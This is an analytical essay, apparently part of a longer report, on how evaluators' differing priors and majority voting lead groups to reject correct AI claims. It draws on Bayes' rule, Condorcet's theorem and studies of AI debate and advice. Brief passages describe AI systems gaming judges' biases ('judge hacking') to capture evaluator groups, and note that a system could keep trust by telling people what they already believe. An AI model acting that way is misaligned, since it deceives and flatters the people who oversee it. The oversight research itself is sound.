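# When many human evaluators with differing priors reject correct AI claims

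## Claims, evaluators and verdict rules

AI systems now produce many answers that the people who receive them cannot fully check. One common approach is to ask several people whether to accept such an answer, then combine their replies into a single decision using a rule, often a majority vote. Each evaluator already has some view of the subject, and those views matter most when the answer is correct and few people expected it.

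In one example, an AI system is asked whether United States policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. It replies that the market existed, which is true. Five people must decide whether to accept this reply, and none of them can look it up. Before reading it, they gave the claim probabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. They all know that the system answers nine in ten such questions correctly.

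The five people are invented, but the question comes from a real experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people chose between true and false statements on ten scientific and technological topics that most of the public knows little about. About half of these judges started from a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

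### Why many people judge AI claims

Much of the demand for human verdicts comes from training, in which people say which of a language model's outputs they prefer and the developer uses those preferences to adjust the model. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives several reasons why such judgments can be systematically wrong, including "idiosyncratic priors", limited attention and moral blind spots. Using a pool of raters at least reduces the effect of any one person's quirks. Groups also judge AI outputs outside training. Volunteers on the social network X rate AI-written fact-checks, and mathematicians assess AI proofs.

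In each of these settings the system may know more than its judges. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. The term's meaning has shifted a little. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) applied it to "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task", for which extra hours of human attention may not be enough.

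Most proposed methods try to replace a judgment people cannot make with easier ones they can. A second AI system might help the judge, or two strong systems might argue opposite sides while the judge picks a winner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes debate and giving the weaker overseer more computing power, but warns that both might fail to scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

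These methods also tend to assume a single reliable judge. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols rely on one human who can judge each piece of a problem clearly and correctly. On hard research questions, experts often disagree about the pieces too. There is some evidence that asking several people helps. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, individuals who read a debate between two AI advisers went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while groups of such judges who voted went from 43.1% to 62.5%. The groups still got more than a third of the questions wrong, compared with the half they would have got wrong by guessing.

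### From prior to posterior

An evaluator's prior is the probability they give a claim before seeing the AI's output, and their posterior is the probability they give it after taking that output into account. The two are linked by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that output is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In the airliner case, the evidence is the AI's reply that the market existed. The AI had a 0.9 chance of giving that reply if the market existed and a 0.1 chance if it did not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

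Bayes' rule says how far the reply should move someone. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p):

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

The evaluator with a prior of 0.20 has prior odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 9 gives posterior odds of 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or about 0.69. By the same steps, the evaluator who started at 0.05 ends at about 0.32. That evaluator has made no mistake in reasoning and now finds the claim more than six times as probable as before, but still thinks it is probably false.

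A system's 90% record justifies 90% confidence in its claim only for an evaluator whose prior was 0.5. An evaluator with any other prior who adopts that figure confuses the probability of the evidence given the claim with the probability of the claim given the evidence, an error with a long history in courtrooms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of an expert who testifies that a defendant's blood matches blood from the crime scene, and that an unrelated person would match 5% of the time. A careless juror concludes that the blood is 95% likely to be the defendant's. But if the prior was 0.01, a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the posterior only to about 0.17.

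### How sure an evaluator needs to be

After forming a posterior, the evaluator still has to accept or reject the claim. They can err by accepting a false claim (false acceptance) or rejecting a true one (false rejection).

Evaluators with AI advisers risk both rejecting correct claims and accepting false ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing from an AI adviser. When the adviser argued against their initial beliefs, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Among people who held mainstream scientific views, it fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Many of these people would have done better to keep their initial beliefs, and an evaluator who never risks rejecting a correct claim will also end up accepting false ones.

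How much caution is right depends on what each error costs. Suppose the posterior is p. Accepting the claim does harm only if it is false, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) times the cost of a false acceptance. Rejecting does harm only if the claim is true, so the expected cost of rejecting is p times the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is at least as good a choice as rejecting when

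$$(1-p) \times C_{\text{false acceptance}} \le p \times C_{\text{false rejection}}$$

and solving for p gives the acceptance threshold t, the posterior at or above which the evaluator accepts:

$$t = \frac{C_{\text{false acceptance}}}{C_{\text{false acceptance}} + C_{\text{false rejection}}}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, t is 0.5. If a false acceptance is three times as bad as a false rejection, t is 0.75, and if it is nine times as bad, t is 0.9. Legal theorists use the same calculation to explain why criminal courts demand more proof than civil ones. The calculation counts only the harm from mistakes, not the benefits of correct decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that including those benefits would make the analysis more complete without changing the basic idea.

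A sound evaluator, in what follows, is someone who updates by Bayes' rule and accepts exactly when the posterior reaches a threshold set in this way. Here is what five sound evaluators do with the reply about airliners, if all of them use the same threshold:

| Prior | Posterior | Accepts at t = 0.5? | Accepts at t = 0.75? | Accepts at t = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.93 | yes | yes | yes |
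| 0.40 | 0.86 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | yes | no | no |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | yes | no | no |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | no | no | no |

Raising the threshold cuts false acceptances but adds false rejections, which can be a poor trade. With t at 0.9, an evaluator whose probabilities are accurate can expect at most one in ten accepted claims to be false. But up to nine in ten rejected claims could be true, depending on how many fall just short of the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 always minimises the expected total number of errors. Setting it higher means tolerating more errors overall to get fewer false acceptances, which may be sensible if a false acceptance could mean a collapsed bridge.

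### Same evidence, different conclusions

The five evaluators read the same reply and agree about the system's record, yet their posteriors range from 0.32 to 0.93. Has at least one of them reasoned badly?

Bayes' rule governs how a belief changes but doesn't specify where it should start. Philosophers call this gap the problem of the priors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, meaning roughly that the person's probabilities don't contradict each other. Objective Bayesians also want a prior to be free of bias, which they usually take to mean spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. How to apply that requirement has long been controversial.

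The economist Robin Hanson takes a harder line in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), concluding that Bayesians who agree closely enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. He imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and who attribute their disagreement to different priors. If those priors came from genes or upbringing, each astronomer has to admit that the same process could just as easily have given them each other's priors, whatever the size of the universe. An astronomer who admits this has no grounds for thinking that one prior tracks the truth better than the other. Hanson's conclusion depends on a consistency condition, which requires a person's prior to match what that person would have believed, from a standpoint before anyone had a prior, on learning which priors everyone would get.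 Other theorists had already disputed whether rationality requires common priors, with Aumann in favour and Morris and Gul unpersuaded.

Hanson's argument is strong against people who hold on to an unexplained hunch. It is much weaker against the five evaluators, because "prior" here is broader than in Hanson's model and covers everything a person believed before seeing the AI's output, including what they had learned by then. One evaluator may have read about Concorde as a child, while another may know only that several attempts to revive supersonic travel have struggled. Hanson would call this a difference in information and would not object to it. Most disagreement among real evaluators probably owes much to such differences, so "sound" will not require that evaluators share a prior.

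### From five judgments to one verdict

A verdict rule is a procedure for combining individual judgments into one group decision. The simplest kind sets a quota, the number of acceptances a claim needs. With five evaluators, majority rule sets a quota of three and unanimity a quota of five. Other rules also depend on who accepts. A bridging rule, for example, requires approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

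A group's decision can be wrong only if there is a fact to be wrong about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* requires that the decision be correct or incorrect by some standard independent of the vote. Claims about airliners, proofs and defendants meet this condition, but matters of taste may not and are excluded here. Given such a standard, a group can commit false acceptance and false rejection just as a person can.

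Under majority rule, the airliner claim gets four votes and is accepted if everyone's threshold is 0.5, but gets only two and fails if it is 0.75. The claim is a surprising truth, meaning a true claim to which most of the evaluators give a low prior.

A larger group may not judge a surprising truth more reliably. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and voters' errors are independent. Both conditions look doubtful when the truth is surprising. At a threshold of 0.75, three of the five sound evaluators vote the wrong way. Their errors are not independent either, because they all rely on shared evidence, meaning evidence that every evaluator sees. If the AI's reply had been false, it would have pushed all five in the wrong direction, and a secret ballot would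 not have prevented this.

A group can also go wrong through capture, a state in which a manipulator can get the group to accept false claims or suppress true ones. The manipulator could be a person, or an AI system that has learned in training which of its judges' biases lead to approval. Carro and colleagues call the second possibility judge hacking.

Real evaluators are often not sound. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people the output of a fictitious AI lie detector, described as either 54% or 89% accurate. People followed the more accurate version more closely, as they should. But the more confident the detector was about a particular statement, the further they departed from its judgment, especially when the judgment was that someone was lying. Some of that gap could be reasonable, since a person who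 thinks lying is rare should stop short of a near-certain accusation. Participants also overrated their own ability to spot lies, which explains some of the gap. Laypeople generally do no better than chance at this task. The participants' involvement either worsened the detector's performance or left it unchanged.

If bad verdicts came only from people like these, the remedy would be to choose and train evaluators more carefully. The harder question is whether a group can fail even when every evaluator in it is sound. Sound evaluators working from imperfect evidence will miss some truths, so one rejected truth about airliners doesn't answer that question. It would be a far more serious failure if a group of sound evaluators regularly rejected surprising truths despite good evidence, or if a manipulator could capture the group without any member breaking Bayes' rule.

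## How one evaluator judges a claim that contradicts a prior

The five people who judged the airliner claim doubted it, but they assumed that the AI system's record of nine correct answers in ten applied to it. An evaluator dealing with a system that knows more than they do may doubt that the record applies. The system might have earned it on easier questions, or might be trying to get this particular claim believed. Such suspicion can be reasonable, but it makes a sound evaluator reject many more true claims.

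### What an assertion is worth from a suspect source

Suppose an AI system, if honest, answers 95% of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind correctly, and it asserts that a claim of that kind is true. If the evaluator is sure that the system is honest, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

Now suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is a manipulator, meaning a source that asserts this claim whether or not it is true. The assertion could then come from an honest system or from a manipulator, and the evaluator has to add up both possibilities:

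$$P(\text{assertion} \mid \text{true}) = 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.96$$

$$P(\text{assertion} \mid \text{false}) = 0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.24$$

The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 0.96 / 0.24 = 4. Suspicion barely changes the chance of hearing the claim if it is true, but it makes hearing it nearly five times as likely if it is false. Writing s for the probability of a manipulator and r for the accuracy of an honest system, the general formula is

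$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{(1-s)\,r + s}{(1-s)(1-r) + s}$$

An evaluator with a prior of 0.05 has prior odds of 1/19. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 4/19, or a posterior of about 0.17. With the same likelihood ratio, an evaluator with a prior of 0.5 reaches a posterior of 0.80. If the threshold for acceptance is 0.5, the first evaluator rejects the claim and the second accepts it, although they have the same opinion of the source.

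| Suspicion before the claim | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a prior of 0.05 | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

If an evaluator suspects a 5% chance of manipulation, the likelihood ratio roughly halves. This hardly changes the judgment of someone with a prior of 0.5, but it moves someone with a prior of 0.05 from the edge of acceptance to a fairly clear rejection.

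Making the AI more accurate doesn't fix this. If an honest system were never wrong, r would be 1 and the ratio would be 1/s. With 20% suspicion, the ratio would be 5, only slightly better than the 4 for a 95% accurate system. The evaluator who starts at 0.05 needs a ratio of 19 to reach a threshold of 0.5, so even an infallible system can't persuade them by assertion alone if they put the chance of manipulation above 1/19, or about 5%. At a threshold of 0.75 they need a ratio of 57, and the limit drops below 2%. Above these limits, the system needs to offer proof of its honesty or evidence that the evaluator can check without trusting it.

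These numbers rest on the strong assumption that a manipulator would be certain to push this claim. If the evaluator thinks a manipulator would have only a one in ten chance of asserting it, because manipulators have many other things to lie about, the ratio is 0.78 / 0.06 = 13. If a manipulator would never assert it, because the claim runs against the manipulator's interests, the ratio returns to 19. So a sound evaluator should be much warier of surprising claims that would be useful to somebody than of other surprising claims.

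### How a correct claim costs the source trust

The assertion also tells the evaluator something about the source. Counting cases makes this easier to see. Imagine 1,000 occasions like this one, with a prior of 0.05 and a 20% chance of a manipulator. On these occasions the evaluator would hear the claim asserted 276 times:

| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Honest system | 38 | 38 |
| Manipulator | 10 | 190 |

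The claim is true in 48 of the 276 cases, which is the posterior of 0.17. The source is a manipulator in 200 of them, or about 72%. The evaluator first thought the system was probably honest and now thinks it is probably not, only because it made a claim they found unlikely. For the evaluator with a prior of 0.5, the same claim raises the probability of a manipulator only from 20% to 33%.

If the system was honest and right, its correct claim has lost it much of the evaluator's trust. Suppose it makes another correct claim on an unrelated subject, and the evaluator again gives the claim a prior of 0.05 and thinks a manipulator would push it. The evaluator now starts with 72% suspicion, so the assertion has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Their belief in the new claim rises from 0.05 to 0.07, and their suspicion of the source rises to 97%, even though both claims were correct.

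If the evaluator later learns from another source that the claim was true, suspicion falls back to 21%, but if the claim turns out to be false, suspicion rises to 83%. A correct system therefore loses trust when it surprises people who never find out who was right. It could keep their trust more easily by agreeing with them. A manipulator of this kind never denies the claim, so denying it removes all suspicion, even if the denial is wrong.

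### Miracles, lotteries and newspapers

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that testimony can't establish a miracle unless it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. In the terms used here, an evaluator's belief in a claim should exceed 0.5 only if the prior probability that the claim is true, times the chance of hearing it if true, is greater than the prior probability that it is false, times the chance of hearing it if false. Hume also considered manipulation. He thought a religious witness might know a story to be false and keep telling it for the sake of a holy cause.

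Richard Price, the minister and mathematician who had prepared Thomas Bayes's work for publication, replied in *Four Dissertations* (1767) that people routinely accept very improbable reports. Before a lottery draw, the chance of any particular result is tiny, yet one newspaper report convinces almost everyone of it.

Price is right about lotteries, and the likelihood ratio explains why. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and the newspaper prints the correct winning number 95% of the time. When it errs, it is equally likely to print any of the 999,999 wrong numbers. A report that a particular ticket won is therefore about 19 million times as likely if the ticket did win as if it lost. This ratio outweighs the odds of about a million to one against that ticket and leaves the reader 95% sure. If the report instead comes from the ticket holder, and there is a 20% chance that this person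 would claim to have won even after losing, the ratio falls to about 5 and the claim remains almost certainly false. Hume's worry applies when the source has a reason to assert that particular improbable thing, which Price's newspaper did not.

A yes-or-no question about an AI's claim is closer to the ticket holder's case, because there is only one way to be wrong. If nobody had a motive to promote the surprising answer, an AI that picks it from thousands of possibilities may deserve more belief than one that says yes to a surprising question.

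*Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, models how this kind of judgment affects what newspapers report. The readers in the model are Bayesians who don't know how good a newspaper is, and they infer that it is better when its reports match what they already believed. A newspaper that wants a good reputation therefore has a reason to slant its reports towards its readers' priors. The slant shrinks when readers can learn the truth independently.

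A poor newspaper in that model merely has worse information, so nobody has to suspect bad faith. The numerical example works similarly if the evaluator sees a 20% chance that the system is just guessing instead of a 20% chance that it is a manipulator. When the system asserts a claim with a prior of 0.05, the probability that it is guessing rises to 57%. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), model an unreliable witness as one whose report has nothing to do with the truth. If a reliable witness is always right, a report raises trust in the witness only when the claim's prior probability exceeds the chance that an unreliable witness would make it.

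People seem to make adjustments like the two in the calculation above. *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) found that people spontaneously rated a source as less reliable when its claim was unexpected, and that they gave a message less weight when they thought its source was unreliable. The experiments don't establish that people adjust by the right amounts, and the studies of AI advisers suggest that they often don't.

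### When a lone adviser contradicts the judge

The most direct test so far is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Researchers recruited 68 people in the United States, some with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and some with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims in 896 sessions. In some sessions, the participant talked to one AI adviser, which argued for a single answer. In others, the participant talked to two advisers, which argued opposite sides. All the advisers were OpenAI's GPT-4o.

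When a lone adviser correctly contradicted a judge, 74.7% of judges ended with the correct answer. When the adviser wrongly contradicted a judge who was correct, 49.3% kept their answer and just over half abandoned it. Judges were thus only about 1.5 times as likely to switch to a right answer as to a wrong one, so they did not distinguish well between good and bad advice.

Judges became less accurate overall when the adviser contradicted them. A sound evaluator with accurate beliefs about an adviser shouldn't expect to lose accuracy by listening, since they can always keep their original answer. So these judges either reasoned badly about the arguments or misjudged the adviser. The overall drop of about four points is small and might be due to chance, but the drop was much larger among judges with mainstream beliefs.

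The model evaluator with a prior of 0.05 rejects the claim even when it is true. These judges erred in the opposite direction. They gave up their answers too easily, including about half the time when the adviser was wrong, which is not what one would expect from very suspicious people.

The advisers' style gave judges little help in telling right advisers from wrong ones. The researchers used two AI models to identify the persuasion strategies in each session. Both right and wrong advisers relied mostly on presenting conflicting evidence. Wrong advisers were a little more likely to urge the judge to think critically about their own view. The models found this in 20% to 23% of claims with a wrong adviser and 15% with a right one. Appeals to emotion and attempts to build rapport were rare, so a judge watching for obvious manipulation would mostly have found none.

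### Adding an opponent

In a debate, two advisers are committed to opposite answers, so the judge will hear each answer defended whether or not it is true. Each bare assertion therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and all the evidence has to come from the arguments. The judge no longer needs to guess whether an adviser has an agenda, because both do.

In the COVID-19 sessions, judges in debates got 70.1% of claims right, about 10% better than those with a single adviser. The gain was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptical ones.

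Debate probably helped people in this experiment, but the evidence that it helped one belief group more than the other is weak. With a single adviser, the odds of a correct judgment were 0.70 times as high for mainstream judges as for sceptical ones. With debate they were 1.10 times as high, which is close to equal, and the researchers suggest that debate may cancel out the effect of prior beliefs. But the estimate of how much debate changed the gap between the groups had a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74, which includes 1, the value that would mean no change.

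The version presented at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference adds claims about climate change and puts debate's advantage over a single adviser at between 4% and 10% across the two subjects. Adding a second subject makes the result less dependent on one unusual topic, and the new range suggests that the original 10% is nearer the top than the middle.

The researchers also replaced the human judges with GPT-4o, giving it personas that matched their demographics and COVID-19 beliefs. These simulated judges got 78.5% of claims right after debates in which the advisers knew the persona, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. Despite their higher accuracy, they were not good stand-ins for the humans. In debates, they agreed with the corresponding human judgments only about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance.

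Elasky and Nakasako tested debate on coding and reasoning tasks, with a weaker AI model as the judge and debaters who chose their own answers. Debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, the judge tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible, and reading the debate made the judge more likely to do so. Both debaters can easily be wrong when a researcher asks an AI system for a new proof or a working program, but not when a question has only two answers and each debater must defend a different one, as in the COVID-19 study.

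### Evaluators who know the model is usually right

In the COVID-19 sessions, the adviser was wrong in most of its disagreements with the judge. An evaluator of a real AI system is more likely to know that the system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Confirmation Bias*. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 two-choice questions each, over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated how probable they thought each answer was. They then saw an answer from GPT-4 and learned that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They spent about 20 minutes per question checking online, without using other AI systems, and then gave a final probability.

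GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants who saw its answers and did their own research were right on 74%, and another group that also received research suggestions from GPT-4 was right on 73%. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct," one wrote of an incorrect answer.

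Finding nothing against a claim is some evidence for it if a search is more likely to find contrary material when the claim is false than when it is true. Suppose a search finds contrary material for 30% of false claims and 10% of true ones. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, in favor of the claim, so an evaluator should become slightly more confident in it, even if it later turns out to be wrong.

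Across many wrong answers, though, average confidence should fall. In this example, 70% of the people researching a wrong answer would find nothing and multiply their odds by 1.3, while the other 30% would find contrary material and divide their odds by 3. On the logarithmic scale that Recchia and colleagues used, the decreases outweigh the increases. Whatever the evidence, if people judge its strength correctly, the average log odds they give to false answers cannot rise as they learn more, but in the experiment it rose.

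This looks like a real error rather than sound trust in a good source, but GPT-4 got only twelve of the questions wrong, and the material that was easy to find on those twelve might have pointed the wrong way. Participants would then have overestimated their searches without necessarily favouring evidence that agreed with the AI. Recchia and colleagues call the effect confirmation bias, but their review of the research suggestions points to a more ordinary explanation for part of it, since experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions would help a non-expert find the error.

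People had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Over the whole process, the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer moved about twice as far when the answer was right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports a similar pattern from an experiment in which 192 people questioned an older model, GPT-3.5, about four problems each. The model's initial answer was right on three of the four. After the conversation, participants had multiplied the odds of the model's answer by about 4.5 on average when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. If a source is right three times in four on balanced yes-or-no questions, its record alone justifies multiplying the odds of its answer by 3.

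Half of those 192 people also read arguments from the model for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more cautious. They multiplied the odds of the model's answer by about 2.9, compared with 5 for those who hadn't read the arguments. They did better on the questions the model had got wrong and somewhat worse on those it had got right, as one would expect when people can't tell very well which is which. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but Recchia and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit on their planned measures, and the probabilities these participants gave were less accurate. Neither group did better than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time.

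This also casts doubt on an encouraging earlier result from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, in which people working with an AI model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who asked the model more were less likely to end up right. The pattern fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise trusting the model, which works well while evaluators know things the model doesn't but provides no protection once they don't.

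### Clinicians who override AI

Medicine offers evidence from experts with plenty of practice at making the relevant judgments. Radiology is the natural field to look at because it accounts for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. With each X-ray, they saw an AI system's probabilities for various diseases, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five senior radiologists.

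The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but seeing them didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average. Seeing the clinical history did, so the radiologists could make good use of extra information in general. Their probabilities also moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. Their assessments improved when the AI was very confident but got worse when it was uncertain.

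Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two separate errors. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. In a simplified form,

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + b \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

where the prior odds include the radiologist's own reading of the image. A sound evaluator has b = 1, and someone who neglects the AI has a lower b.

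Radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds of disease by 4, and the AI's prediction would also multiply them by 4 if it were the only evidence. If the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds almost no information. For a patient with a 10% chance of disease before the scan, the radiologist's estimate should rise to about 31%, but counting the shadow twice raises it to 64%.

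Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that radiologists who underweighted the AI's prediction but made no other error would still be better off for having seen it. Excessive caution alone therefore can't make diagnoses worse, though it can waste good advice. Diagnoses can get worse when radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent. The estimates imply that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who has seen the AI's prediction.

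Evidence of the same reluctance extends well beyond chest X-rays. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Four datasets were medical, covering skin cancer and lesions found during colonoscopies. The others included fake videos, news headlines and predictions of whether offenders would be arrested again. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

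These figures and the COVID-19 results are close to mirror images:

| When the AI and the person disagreed | Lone adviser on COVID-19 claims | Ten advice datasets |
|---|---|---|
| How often the AI was right | 37% | 62% |
| People adopting the AI's answer when it was right | 75% | 34% |
| People adopting the AI's answer when it was wrong | 51% | 20% |
| Final accuracy | 59% | 52% |
| Accuracy if people had always kept their own answer | 63% | 38% |
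| Accuracy if people had always adopted the AI's answer | 37% | 62% |

The last three figures for the ten datasets are calculated from the published percentages. The settings differ too much for a careful comparison, since one adviser argued at length in conversation and the others mostly supplied a prediction. Still, people readily followed the AI where it was usually wrong and resisted it where it was usually right. In both cases they were only 1.5 to 1.7 times as likely to adopt a correct answer as an incorrect one. When people distinguish correct from incorrect advice this poorly, their accuracy depends heavily on whether their general willingness to take advice matches how often the adviser is right.

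Berger and colleagues separately measure how much AI advice people take and how well they tell correct advice from incorrect advice. They find that people take too little advice and discriminate poorly. Which problem matters more depends on the task. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time without help, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Taking more advice would have improved their results considerably, even if they got no better at spotting the AI's errors. When the task was classifying book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so only better discrimination would have helped much.

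Explaining the AI's reasoning had no consistent effect on either problem. For expert dermatologists, advice with explanations was no better than advice without them. A method that avoids advice did better in all ten datasets. The person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person answers without seeing either answer. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, the second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. So when people rejected correct advice, others could often reach the same answer on their own.

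### Separating caution from bias

Some of this reluctance can be consistent with Bayes' rule, as the suspicious evaluator at the start shows. Because they see a 20% chance of manipulation, their ratio for an assertion falls from 19 to 4. An observer who knows only that the system is honest and 95% accurate would estimate this evaluator's b at 0.47 and conclude that they neglect more than half of the evidence, even though they followed Bayes' rule exactly. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and take no position on whether their radiologists broke Bayes' rule or applied it to a mistaken picture of the AI.

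A yes-or-no decision can depend on how bad the evaluator thinks each kind of error would be, as well as on what the evaluator believes. In one of the skin cancer datasets, dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a lesion. A doctor who thinks a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy should often overrule an AI that classifies a lesion as benign, even when the AI is probably right. Scoring the doctor only on accuracy would make a sensible threshold for ordering a biopsy look like stubbornness. The radiology experiment is better on this point because the radiologists reported probabilities as well as decisions.

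Existing data can show that some people judge claims badly, have inaccurate beliefs about the source, or both. This is true of people who do worse with advice than without it, and of people whose confidence in false answers rises on average as they investigate. The data are much less able to show which fault is responsible, because a radiologist who has never seen the AI's error rates could give the same answers as one who knows them but discounts them out of professional pride.

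Asking evaluators about the source as well as the claim would help distinguish bias from caution. Two evaluators with different priors who trust the source equally, and suspect it of the same motives, should multiply their odds that the claim is true by the same amount. If the one who dislikes the claim multiplies by 2 and the other by 4, the difference is due to bias.

Asking evaluators how much they trust the source both before and after the claim could also reveal a subtler mistake. The evaluator with a prior of 0.05 rightly becomes 72% sure that the source is a manipulator, but might then judge the same claim again using that 72% in place of the original 20%. This counts the claim's improbability twice and leaves their belief in the claim at 0.07 instead of 0.17. Correcting the mistake would more than double that belief, but they would still reject the claim at a threshold of 0.5.

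## How voting turns individual caution into collective rejection

The evaluator who saw a 20% chance of manipulation gave the AI system's assertion a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose a whole population of sound evaluators shares this suspicion and accepts a claim when its posterior reaches 0.5. They then accept a claim only if their prior odds are at least 1/4, which is a prior of 0.2. If 40% of them have priors that high for some surprising truth, a randomly chosen evaluator accepts it with probability 0.4. A majority vote among several evaluators is more likely to reject this claim than a single evaluator is, and adding more voters makes rejection even more likely.

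### Condorcet's theorem and its reverse

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent voters who each have the same probability p, above one half, of being right. For an odd number n of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

which rises with n and approaches 1. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that is weighted towards the truth. As the tosses accumulate, the share of right votes settles near p, and if p is above one half, that share ends up above one half too.

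A large group can almost always reach the right verdict even if each member is only slightly better than chance. *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen, 2025) gives the example of jurors who are each right with probability 0.51. A jury of 100 reaches the wrong verdict about 38% of the time and ties another 8%. A jury of 100,000 is wrong about once in ten billion trials.

The same arithmetic works against the truth when p is below one half. If those jurors were right with probability 0.49, the jury of 100,000 would reach the right verdict about once in ten billion trials. For the surprising truth above, p is 0.4:

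| Panel size | Probability that a majority accepts the truth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |

Everyone on these panels followed Bayes' rule, and the AI's assertion was real evidence for the claim. Individually, the evaluators would have accepted it four times in ten, but voting made rejection almost certain.

When everyone sees the same evidence and uses the same threshold, a very large panel behaves like a single evaluator with the median prior. If the median prior is 0.1, that evaluator needs a likelihood ratio of 9 to reach a probability of 0.5. The panel will almost certainly reject the claim at a ratio of 8 and accept it at 10. This difference has much less effect on whether one randomly chosen evaluator accepts the claim, because it changes the verdicts of only the few people whose priors are near 0.1.

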